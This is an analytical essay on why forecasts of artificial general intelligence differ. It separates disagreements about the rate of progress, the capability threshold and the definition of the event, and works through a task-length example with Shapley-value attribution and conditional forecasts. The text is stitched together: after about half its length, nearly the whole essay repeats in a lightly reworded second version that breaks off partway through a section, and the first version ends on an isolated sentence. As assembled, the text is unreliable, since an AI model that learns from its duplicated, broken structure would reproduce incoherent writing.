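# Why AI forecasts disagree: rates of progress, capability thresholds and definitions

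## Rate, threshold and definition: three ways AI forecasts differ

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability and what will follow. They most often predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some survey researchers, some run prediction markets, some extend trends in computing power or test scores, and many rely on personal judgement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, sort published views into camps whose dates for AGI range from the late 2020s to the 2050s or later. Another camp may accept an early date for the technology but expect no economic transformation before the 2040s.

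Two forecasters whose predictions differ by twenty years may disagree about rate, threshold or definition. In a rate disagreement, they expect AI to improve at different speeds. In a threshold disagreement, they may agree about the speed but differ over how capable AI has to be before the predicted effect occurs. In a definition disagreement, they use one name for two different events. Each kind of disagreement is settled differently. A year or two of measurements can do much to settle a disagreement about rates, but forecasters can still disagree about thresholds however much of this data they have. They can resolve a disagreement about definitions without any data, by agreeing on a sentence that defines the event.

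Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement but not all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They base this judgement on reading the literature and don't estimate how much of the disagreement definitions explain. Such an estimate would require a more exact account of what a forecast is.

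### Capability, effect and event

Let C(t) be how capable AI is at time t, and let f be the function that converts capability into an effect on the world. Then f(C(t)) is the size of the effect at time t, such as the share of software projects that AI finishes alone or the addition to yearly economic growth. Let x be how large the effect must be to count as the event. A dated forecast is an estimate of T, the first time at which f(C(t)) reaches x. If C and f only ever rise, f reaches x at some capability level H, and T is the date when C reaches H.

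Rate disagreement concerns C, threshold disagreement concerns f, and definition disagreement concerns x. Here x is shorthand for whatever counts as the event having happened, since two definitions may differ in the kind of effect they require as well as its size. The function f also includes delays in adoption. A capable system does not affect the economy until firms buy it, regulators allow it and staff learn to work with it, and two people can agree on every technical fact but disagree about whether this will take one year or twenty. Two economists might also disagree about the effect of AI at every level of capability, not only at the point where f crosses x. This more general case is called "conditional-effects disagreement".

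In everyday talk, people blur the distinction between f and x. A reader's comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who was asked in 2023 when AI would reach something like human level. His answer began, "It depends on the thresholds." In the terms used here, he was mostly talking about x, what people agree to call human level. Two people have a threshold disagreement in the strict sense only when they have the same event in mind and differ over what it would take to bring it about.

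Sarma and colleagues find three disputes behind AGI dates, and two of them fit the model directly. The dispute over whether larger versions of current systems will get to AGI, or whether fundamentally new methods have to come first, is about C, and the dispute over how quickly capable systems would transform the economy is about f. The third, over how fast AI will improve once it matches people, is harder to fit. If AI systems take over AI research, then C speeds up because C is already high. A forecaster who expects an explosion of progress in 2029 therefore holds a belief about a rate that depends on a belief about a threshold, which is how good AI must be before it accelerates its own development. The model can include this, since C may be any rising curve, but "the rate" is then the shape of a whole curve rather than a single number.

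### Two tests

To find a definition disagreement, an analyst can write down a test that a third party could use to settle whether the event has happened, then ask both people for new dates. Forecasters call such a test an operationalisation. If the gap between the dates closes, the disagreement was about x, the definition. If a gap remains, the analyst can give both people the same capability path, for instance "assume that AI reaches this level in 2028 and that level in 2030", and ask again. Any gap still left comes from f, the threshold, and the part that closed came from C, the capability path. The written test should come first because two people who agree about the path but mean different things by AGI will still give different dates, and an analyst who skipped the test would wrongly attribute that gap to a threshold.

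Forecasters can define their terms in different ways. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI was once a term used in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or closely related terms. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The review by Sarma and colleagues describes "high-level machine intelligence" in one part as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "takeoff" as the time from human-level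 to superintelligent AI, while the researcher Paul Christiano defines it by how fast the world economy doubles.

The most common mix-up is probably between forecasts of different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company; it is deployed in widely used products; and it measurably changes productivity or the labour market. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

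Some definitions make x depend on the state of the world in a way that is hard to undo. In *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, Stein-Perlman imagines that the AI of 2025 would, with no further progress, take ten years to bring about a new industrial revolution, and that the AI of 2026 would take one. The AI of 2026 would then be credited with the transition, although the AI of 2025 was capable enough to cause it. The definition leaves it unclear whether the 2025 AI was transformative, and any answer depends on how quickly society adopts technology as well as on the system. Stein-Perlman prefers operationalisations that track something people care about, are concrete and easy to forecast, and, if possible, depend only on the properties of the AI. Anyone who asks for a date should also state whether they mean when the event becomes feasible or when it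 happens, and whether the forecaster should assume that no catastrophe comes first. Asking only about feasibility removes most of the adoption delay from f.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, defines a capability level before comparing timelines. The level, "Exceptional AGI", is a system at least as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Short timelines" then means that such a system is developed before the end of the decade. This definition narrows the threshold a good deal, but two readers could still disagree about which tasks make up a wide range.

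### Two forecasters and a task-length threshold

The division is easier to see with a numerical measure of capability, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the time horizon. METR runs a model on many tasks, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The estimate is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

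Suppose that AI now has a time horizon of 16 hours, a figure invented for this example. In their most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Suppose also that two forecasters, A and B, have signed a written agreement that the event happens when outside auditors certify that a leading AI laboratory has run for a month without human researchers and with no loss of output. So x is the same for both.

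Forecaster A expects the time horizon to double every 4 months and thinks that the laboratory can run itself once AI handles tasks of 160 hours, about a working month. Forecaster B expects a doubling every 8 months and thinks that it takes 16,000 hours, about eight working years, because research depends on long projects that nobody can cut into month-long pieces. With a constant doubling time d and a threshold H, the date is

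T = d × log₂(H / 16).

For A, 160 hours is ten times the present horizon, so reaching it takes 3.32 doublings, or 13.3 months at 4 months each. For B, 16,000 hours is a thousand times the present horizon, so reaching it takes 9.97 doublings, or 79.7 months at 8 months each. The two forecasts are 66.4 months apart.

Now swap one assumption at a time. The table gives the date, in months from now, for every combination.

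| | Threshold 160 hours | Threshold 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 13.3 (forecaster A) | 39.9 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 26.6 | 79.7 (forecaster B) |

If A adopts B's rate and keeps the 160-hour threshold, the date moves from 13.3 to 26.6 months, an addition of 13.3. If A instead adopts B's threshold and keeps the fast rate, the date moves to 39.9 months, an addition of 26.6. Together the two changes account for 39.9 months of a gap of 66.4. The other 26.6 months are interaction: they appear only when both assumptions change, because a slower doubling costs more time the more doublings there are to wait for. (The same few figures keep coming up because both thresholds are round powers of ten above the present horizon, so every date is a multiple of 13.3.)

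The constant doubling time makes the strong assumption that each tenfold increase in task length is the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere it rises almost in step with the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. B's threshold lies at thousands of hours, where the regular rise is an extrapolation. If very long tasks are harder than the logarithmic trend implies, B's date is too early even if B is right about today's pace.

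### Dividing the gap

The share of the 66.4-month gap due to the rate depends on which assumption changes first in going from A to B. If the rate changes first, it accounts for 13.3 months (20% of the gap), which leaves 53.2 for the threshold. If the threshold changes first, it accounts for 26.6 months, which leaves 39.9 (60% of the gap) for the rate.

Banks have the same problem when two runs of a loss forecast differ because the loans, the economic scenario and the models have all changed. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, show that every order of replacement adds up to the full gap and that, where inputs interact, different orders credit them with different amounts. Their remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. One works through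 every possible order and averages what each input contributed. For A and B there are two orders:

- Rate: (13.3 + 39.9) / 2 = 26.6 months
- Threshold: (53.2 + 26.6) / 2 = 39.9 months

The parts add up to 66.4 months, allowing for rounding, and the rate accounts for 40% of the gap. Averaging splits the interaction in half, with 13.3 months going to each side. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives the general rule that an interaction among any number of inputs is divided equally among them.

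The case for this rule is that no other rule has all four properties set out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). The shares add up to the whole. Inputs that play the same role get the same share. An input that never changes the result gets nothing, so if A and B had agreed about the rate, the rate's share would be zero. And if two results are added together, their shares add too. An earlier paper by Mei and Lin, *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), gives the same properties as the reason for using the rule to explain why a bank's forecasts missed. These properties make the rule a sensible convention, but the equal split of the interaction is still a choice rather than a fact about A and B. A reader who sees "40% of the gap is rate" should know that other splits could have given 20% or 60%.

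Ratios avoid the difficulty in this example. B's date is six times as far away as A's, and because the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, the six splits exactly into 2 × 3. B's doublings take twice as long, and B needs three times as many. No interaction is left over, and the order in which you change the two assumptions makes no difference. Because growth is exponential, a 100-fold difference in thresholds makes only a threefold difference in waiting time. The split would no longer be exact if B's forecast included a fixed two-year adoption delay, because the wait would no longer be a product of two numbers.

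The averaging method extends to definitions. Suppose A and B had argued about "AGI" without the written test, and B's 16,000 hours belonged to a stricter event than the one A had in mind. For the self-running laboratory, B would set the threshold at 1,600 hours. B's date for that event is 53.2 months, so using the written test would by itself remove 26.6 months from the gap. Rate, threshold and definition can be changed in six orders, and averaging over them attributes 26.6 months to the rate and 19.9 each to the threshold and the definition. Mei and Lin point out that the work grows quickly, because k inputs have 2^k combinations. Three inputs require six mixed forecasts in addition to the two that A and B made.

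The method requires those mixed forecasts to make sense, and this is its weakest point when the inputs are people's beliefs. B may expect slow progress because long projects are hard in a way that short tasks are not, and may set a high threshold for the same reason. No thoughtful person would then combine B's threshold with A's rate. Mei and Lin advise merging inputs that cannot change independently, which here would mean giving up on separating rate from threshold. A similar problem can arise in a large group of forecasters if those who expect slow progress also tend to set high thresholds. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* explains that under the Shapley rule, an input with no effect of its own can receive a positive share merely because it is correlated with one that has an effect.

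### What a date leaves open

All of this assumed that A and B had revealed their reasoning. Usually forecasters give only a date, and many different beliefs lead to the same one. B's 79.7 months follow from a doubling every 8 months and a threshold of 16,000 hours, but also from a doubling every 24 months and a threshold of 160 hours, or a doubling every 4 months and a threshold of 16 million hours. Someone who shares both of A's assumptions and adds an adoption delay of 66.4 months also arrives at 79.7 months. Statisticians call this an identification problem: for any date and any rising path that gets high enough, some threshold makes the path produce that date. More forecasters or more precise dates would not show which beliefs led to a forecast.

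Agreement between forecasts is therefore no safer to interpret than disagreement. Three people who all forecast 79.7 months, using the three combinations of rate and threshold above, expect very different progress in the near future. A year from now, the person who assumes a 4-month doubling time expects a time horizon of 128 hours, while those who assume 8 and 24 months expect about 45 and 23 hours respectively.

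Conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event or scenario occurs, can show reasons for disagreement that are hidden when forecasters give only a date. If A and B are asked when the auditors would sign if the time horizon doubled every 4 months, A answers 13.3 months and B answers 39.9. Both now assume the same path, so the remaining 26.6-month gap comes from the threshold. That gap would be 53.2 months if the question specified a doubling every 8 months, so any report of it has to state the assumed path. Forecasters can also be asked about a level, with no assumed path, such as whether the laboratory will be able to run itself if AI reaches a time horizon of 160 hours. A says yes and B says no. Asking how long after that point the audit would succeed reveals any adoption delay.

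Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that forecasts of AI's economic effects are always joint forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will spread through the economy. In their survey, they therefore asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what growth and employment would be under each scenario. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption.

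The technique has limits. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who read the same "rapid" scenario may picture different systems, for instance if one gives more weight to its robots and the other to its software. Even if they read it the same way, one may imagine progress that just qualifies as rapid and the other progress far beyond that. In both cases, some of their apparent disagreement about f is actually about C. Assuming rapid progress also means assuming whatever would have caused it, such as enormous investment or light regulation, and those conditions may affect the economy directly. A question that specifies one measurable level and some of the surrounding conditions is less prone to these problems, but it covers less.

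Conditional answers also show how soon evidence could arrive. A and B's dispute about the rate should be mostly settled within a year, when the measured horizon will be closer to either A's forecast of 128 hours or B's of 45. Nobody can test A's threshold until AI reaches 160 hours, which would take 13 months at A's rate and 27 at B's. If the laboratory doesn't run itself at that point, A is wrong about the threshold, but B's figure of 16,000 hours will remain untested for years.

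### Disagreement and uncertainty

So far A and B have each been certain, but real forecasters seldom are. Within-forecaster uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that one person considers possible, while between-forecaster disagreement is the spread of expected outcomes across people. The two are easy to confuse because both widen the range of dates on a chart.

Suppose forecaster A is certain of 13.3 months and forecaster B is certain of 79.7 months. Pooling their forecasts with equal weight gives a 50% chance of each date. The result would be the same if A and B each gave even odds to the two dates, though they would then agree completely and both be very uncertain. The pooled forecast therefore can't show how much of the spread comes from disagreement between forecasters and how much from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The law of total variance can separate the two, but only with each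 forecaster's full probability distribution.

Resolving a disagreement may therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place. If economists each think that growth could be anything from 1% to 6%, and their central guesses run from 2% to 3%, agreeing on one central guess would barely narrow the range a government has to plan for. But two people whose ranges overlap may still disagree in a way that matters, because one gives an outcome a 2% chance and the other gives it 30%.

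### Superforecasters, cruxes and joint studies

Much of the research on these disputes compares AI specialists with superforecasters, generalists who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. As Karger and colleagues note, the term comes from research on geopolitical questions, so superforecasters earned the title mostly by predicting events such as elections and wars. That record is a reason to take their judgement seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be as accurate about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results are evidence about C, but they don't show who has the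 better view of f, where knowledge of how institutions absorb new technology might matter more.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view on the main dispute. "Will the time horizon exceed 100 hours within a year?" is one for A and B. If the answer is yes and B adopts the 4-month doubling, B's date falls to 39.9 months and the gap shrinks by 60%. If the answer is no and A adopts the 8-month doubling, A's date rises only to 26.6 months and the gap shrinks by 20%. Because one answer can narrow the gap three times as much as the other, researchers who rate cruxes weight each answer's effect on the gap by its probability.

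In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study under rules they all accept. They agree on the wording of the questions and what will count as evidence before they see the results, so whoever turns out to be wrong cannot easily dispute either one afterwards. Both sides must agree on how to measure the terms they use, which makes it hard to overlook a difference in definitions, though the study cannot force anyone to change their mind.

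### When capability is not a single number

The model treats capability as one quantity that rises until it reaches a threshold. Some AI researchers object that no such quantity exists, because AI is far better at some things than at others. As Sarma and colleagues present the objection, a system might write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning. If abilities stay that uneven, there is no single dimension to track and no agreed way to combine the separate abilities. The question of when AGI will arrive would then have no well-defined answer.

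Whether a current model passes a capability threshold can depend on which skills are measured. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record, but in software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If the threshold were 165, only Astra would pass on the overall index, and only Fable 5.1 would pass in software engineering. Results also differ outside tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

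Uneven abilities rule out some definitions of AGI, but not all of them. Sarma and colleagues observe that if AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition stays coherent however uneven a system's abilities are. In the model, C becomes a list of abilities, each with its own expert level, and the event occurs when the last ability reaches its level. A forecast of AGI is then a forecast about whichever ability lags behind the rest. Forecasters still have to list the tasks and define expert level for each, which is hard, but any operationalisation requires the same work.

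I think the reply succeeds against the charge of incoherence and leaves a practical problem standing.

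## Rate, threshold and definition: three ways AI forecasts differ

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability and what will follow. They most often forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some survey researchers, some run prediction markets, some extend trends in computing power or test scores, and many rely on personal judgement. Their answers differ widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort published views into camps whose dates for AGI range from the late 2020s to the 2050s or later. Another camp may accept an early date for AGI but still expect no economic transformation before the 2040s.

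Two forecasters whose predictions are twenty years apart may disagree about rate, threshold or definition. In a rate disagreement, they expect AI to improve at different speeds. In a threshold disagreement, they may agree about the speed but differ over how capable AI must be before the predicted effect occurs. In a definition disagreement, they use the same name for two different events. The distinction matters because each kind is resolved differently. A year or two of measurements can do much to resolve a disagreement about rates, but a disagreement about thresholds can persist however much of this data is collected. Forecasters can resolve a disagreement about definitions without any data, by agreeing on a definition.

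Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement but not all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This is a judgement from reading the literature, and they don't estimate how much of the disagreement definitions explain. Estimating that requires a more exact account of what a forecast is.

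### Capability, effect and event

Let C(t) be AI's capability at time t, and let f be the function that turns capability into an effect on the world, so that f(C(t)) is the size of the effect at time t. The effect could be the share of software projects that AI finishes alone, or the addition to yearly economic growth. Let x be the size of effect that counts as the event. A dated forecast is an estimate of T, the first time f(C(t)) reaches x. If C and f only ever rise, f reaches x at some capability level H, and T is the date when C reaches H.

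Rate disagreement concerns C, threshold disagreement concerns f, and definition disagreement concerns x. Two definitions may differ in the kind of effect they require as well as its size, so x is shorthand for whatever counts as the event having happened. The function f also includes delays in adoption. A capable system in a laboratory does not affect the economy until firms buy it, regulators allow it and staff learn to work with it. Two people can agree on every technical fact while one expects this to take a year and the other expects twenty. People can also disagree about f beyond the point where it crosses x. Two economists might disagree about the effect of AI at every level of capability, and this more general case is called "conditional-effects disagreement".

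Everyday talk blurs f and x. A reader's comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes a 2023 answer by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about when AI would reach something like human level. His answer began, "It depends on the thresholds." In the terms used here, he was mostly talking about x, which is what people agree to call human level. Two people have a threshold disagreement in the strict sense only when they have the same event in mind and differ over what it would take to bring it about.

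Two of the three disputes that Sarma and colleagues find behind AGI dates fit the model directly. Whether larger versions of current systems will reach AGI, or whether fundamentally new methods have to come first, is a question about C. How quickly capable systems would transform the economy is a question about f. The third dispute, over how fast AI will improve once it matches people, is harder to fit. If AI systems take over AI research, C rises faster because it is already high. A forecaster who expects an explosion of progress in 2029 therefore bases a belief about a rate on a belief about a threshold, namely how good AI must be before it accelerates its own development. The model still applies, since C may be any rising curve, but "the rate" then means the shape of the whole curve rather than a single number.

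### Two tests

An analyst can find a definition disagreement by writing down a test that a third party could apply to settle whether the event has happened, then asking both people for new dates. Forecasters call such a test an operationalisation. If the gap between the dates closes, the disagreement was about the definition, x. If a gap remains, the analyst can give both people the same capability path, for instance "assume that AI reaches this level in 2028 and that level in 2030", and ask again. Any reduction in the gap at this step came from different capability paths, C, and what is left comes from different thresholds, f. The written test should come first because two people who agree about the path but mean different things by AGI will still give different dates, and an analyst who skipped the test would wrongly attribute the difference to a threshold.

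AI forecasts can differ because their terms have several definitions. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI was once a term used in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or closely related terms. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The same term can also refer to two different events. In one part of the review by Sarma and colleagues, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another it means systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.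 The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, while the researcher Paul Christiano ties it to how fast the economy doubles.

The most common mix-up is probably between stages of a capability's development and use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity or the labour market. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

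Some definitions include the state of the world in x, and it is hard to separate out again. Stein-Perlman gives an example in *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*. Suppose the AI of 2025 would, with no further progress, need ten years to bring about a new industrial revolution, and the AI of 2026 would need one. The AI of 2026 then gets the credit for the transition, although the AI of 2025 was capable enough to cause it. The definition leaves open whether the 2025 system was transformative, and any answer depends on how quickly society adopts new technology as well as on the system. Stein-Perlman would prefer operationalisations that are concrete, easy to forecast, related to something people care about and, if possible, dependent only on the properties of the AI. Anyone who asks for a date should also state whether they mean when the event becomes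 feasible or when it happens, and whether the forecaster should assume that no catastrophe comes first. Asking only about feasibility removes most of the adoption delay from f.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a capability level called "Exceptional AGI" before discussing timelines. A system at this level is at least as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Short timelines" then means that such a system is developed before the end of the decade. This narrows the meaning of AGI a good deal, but two readers could still disagree about which tasks make up a wide range.

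### Two forecasters and a task-length threshold

Measuring capability as a number, the time horizon, makes these three differences easier to see. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled human would need. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates it. METR runs a model on many tasks, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

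Suppose that AI now has a time horizon of 16 hours, a hypothetical figure. In METR's latest account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Suppose also that two forecasters, A and B, have agreed in writing that the event happens when outside auditors certify that a leading AI laboratory has run for a month without human researchers and with no loss of output. x is therefore the same for both forecasters.

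Forecaster A expects the time horizon to double every 4 months and thinks that the laboratory can run itself once AI handles tasks of 160 hours, about a working month. Forecaster B expects a doubling every 8 months and thinks that it takes 16,000 hours, about eight working years, because research depends on long projects that nobody can cut into month-long pieces. With a constant doubling time d and a threshold H, the date is

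T = d × log₂(H / 16).

For A, 160 hours is ten times the present horizon, which takes 3.32 doublings, or 13.3 months at 4 months each. For B, 16,000 hours is a thousand times the present horizon, which takes 9.97 doublings, or 79.7 months at 8 months each. The two forecasts are 66.4 months apart.

Now swap one assumption at a time. The table gives the date, in months from now, for every combination.

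| | Threshold 160 hours | Threshold 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 13.3 (forecaster A) | 39.9 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 26.6 | 79.7 (forecaster B) |

If A adopts B's rate and keeps the 160-hour threshold, the date moves from 13.3 to 26.6 months, an addition of 13.3. If A instead adopts B's threshold and keeps the fast rate, the date moves to 39.9 months, an addition of 26.6. Together the two changes account for 39.9 months of a gap of 66.4. The other 26.6 months are interaction: they appear only when both assumptions change, because a slower doubling costs more time the more doublings there are to wait for. (The same few figures keep coming up because both thresholds are round powers of ten above the present horizon, so every date is a multiple of 13.3.)

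The constant doubling time is a strong assumption about task difficulty as well as the speed of progress, because it treats each tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. B's threshold is at thousands of hours, where the regular rise is an extrapolation. If very long tasks are harder than that extrapolation implies, B's date is too early even if B is right about today's pace.

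### Dividing the gap

The rate explains either 20% or 60% of the 66.4-month gap between A and B, depending on which assumption changes first. Changing the rate first accounts for 13.3 months and leaves 53.2 for the threshold. Changing the threshold first accounts for 26.6 months and leaves 39.9 for the rate.

Banks have the same problem when two runs of a loss forecast differ because the loans, the economic scenario and the models have all changed. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, show that every order of replacement adds up to the full gap and that, where inputs interact, different orders credit them with different amounts. Their remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. One works through every possible order and averages what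 each input contributed. For A and B there are two orders:

- Rate: (13.3 + 39.9) / 2 = 26.6 months
- Threshold: (53.2 + 26.6) / 2 = 39.9 months

The parts add up to 66.4 months, allowing for rounding, and the rate accounts for 40% of the gap. Averaging splits the interaction equally, with 13.3 months going to each side. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives the general rule that an interaction among any number of inputs is divided equally among them.

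The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with all four properties set out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). The shares add up to the whole. Inputs that play the same role get the same share. An input that never changes the result gets nothing, so if A and B had agreed about the rate, the rate's share would be zero. If two results are added together, their shares add too. Mei and Lin's *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) cites the same properties in favour of using the rule to explain why a bank's forecasts missed. These properties make the Shapley value a sensible convention, but the equal split of the interaction is still a choice rather than a fact about A and B. Where it attributes 40% of the gap to the rate, other splits could have attributed 20% or 60%.

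Ratios avoid the difficulty in this example. The time to each date is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. B's date is six times as far away as A's because B's doublings take twice as long and B needs three times as many of them. No interaction is left over, and the order makes no difference. The ratios also show how much exponential growth shrinks a disagreement about thresholds, since the thresholds differ by a factor of 100 but the numbers of doublings differ by only a factor of 3. The split would no longer be exact if B's forecast included a fixed adoption delay of two years, because the time to B's date would then not be a product of two numbers.

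The averaging method also works for definitions. Suppose that A and B had skipped the written test and argued about "AGI", and that B's 16,000 hours was the threshold for a stricter event than A had in mind. For the self-running laboratory, B would set the threshold at 1,600 hours. B's date for that event is 53.2 months away, so the written test alone removes 26.6 months from the gap. Rate, threshold and definition are then three separate inputs, which can be changed in six orders. Averaging over those orders attributes 26.6 months of the gap to the rate and 19.9 each to the threshold and the definition. Mei and Lin point out that the work grows quickly, because k inputs have 2^k combinations. With three inputs, someone has to supply six mixed forecasts in addition to the two that A and B made.

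The method requires those mixed forecasts to make sense, which is its weakest point when the inputs are people's beliefs. B may expect slow progress because long projects are hard in a way that short tasks are not, and may set a high threshold for the same reason. "B's threshold with A's rate" would then describe a view that no thoughtful person holds. Mei and Lin advise merging inputs that cannot change independently, but here that would mean giving up on separating rate from threshold. A similar problem can arise in a large group of forecasters if those who expect slow progress also tend to set high thresholds. This calls for caution because, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* explains, the Shapley rule can give a positive share to an input with no effect of its own merely because it moves together with one that has an effect.

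### What a date leaves open

The comparison so far assumed that A and B had revealed their reasoning. Usually forecasters give only a date, and many different beliefs lead to the same one. B's 79.7 months follow from a doubling every 8 months and a threshold of 16,000 hours, but also from a doubling every 24 months and a threshold of 160 hours, or a doubling every 4 months and a threshold of 16 million hours. Someone who shares both of A's assumptions and adds an adoption delay of 66.4 months also arrives at 79.7 months. Statisticians call this an identification problem. For any date and any rising path, some threshold makes the two fit, so more forecasters or more precise dates would not show which beliefs produced a forecast.

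Agreement between forecasts is therefore no easier to interpret than disagreement. Three people can all forecast 79.7 months, using the three combinations of rate and threshold above, and still be surprised by different results in the near future. A year from now, the person who assumes a 4-month doubling time expects a time horizon of 128 hours, the one who assumes 8 months expects about 45 hours, and the one who assumes 24 months expects about 23 hours.

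Conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event or scenario occurs, can show why two forecasters give different dates. If A and B are asked when the auditors would sign, assuming that the time horizon doubles every 4 months, A answers 13.3 months and B answers 39.9. Both answers assume the same rate of progress, so the remaining gap of 26.6 months comes from the threshold. With a doubling every 8 months, the remaining gap would be 53.2 months, so the assumed doubling time has to be reported with the gap. A question about a capability level doesn't need an assumed rate. When asked whether the laboratory will be able to run itself if AI reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, A says yes and B says no. A follow-up question about how long after that point the audit would succeed reveals any adoption delay.

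In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how it will spread through the economy. They therefore asked survey respondents for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for forecasts of growth and employment under each scenario. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption.

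Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who read the same "rapid" scenario may picture different systems, perhaps because one gives more weight to its robots and the other to its software. Even if they read it the same way, one may imagine progress that just qualifies as rapid and the other progress far beyond it. In both cases an analyst would mistake some disagreement about C for disagreement about f. Assuming rapid progress also means assuming whatever caused it, such as enormous investment or light regulation, and those conditions may affect the economy directly. A question that specifies one measurable level and something about the surrounding world is less prone to these problems, but it also covers less.

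Conditional answers also show how soon evidence could arrive. A and B's dispute about the rate should be mostly settled within a year, when the measured horizon will be nearer to 128 hours or to 45. Their dispute about the threshold can't be tested until AI reaches 160 hours, which takes 13 months on A's path and 27 on B's. People can then see whether the laboratory runs itself. If it doesn't, A is wrong about the threshold, but B's figure of 16,000 hours will remain untested for years.

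### Disagreement and uncertainty

So far A and B have each been certain, but real forecasters seldom are. Within-forecaster uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that one person considers possible, while between-forecaster disagreement is the spread of expected outcomes across people. The two are easy to confuse because both widen the range of dates on a chart.

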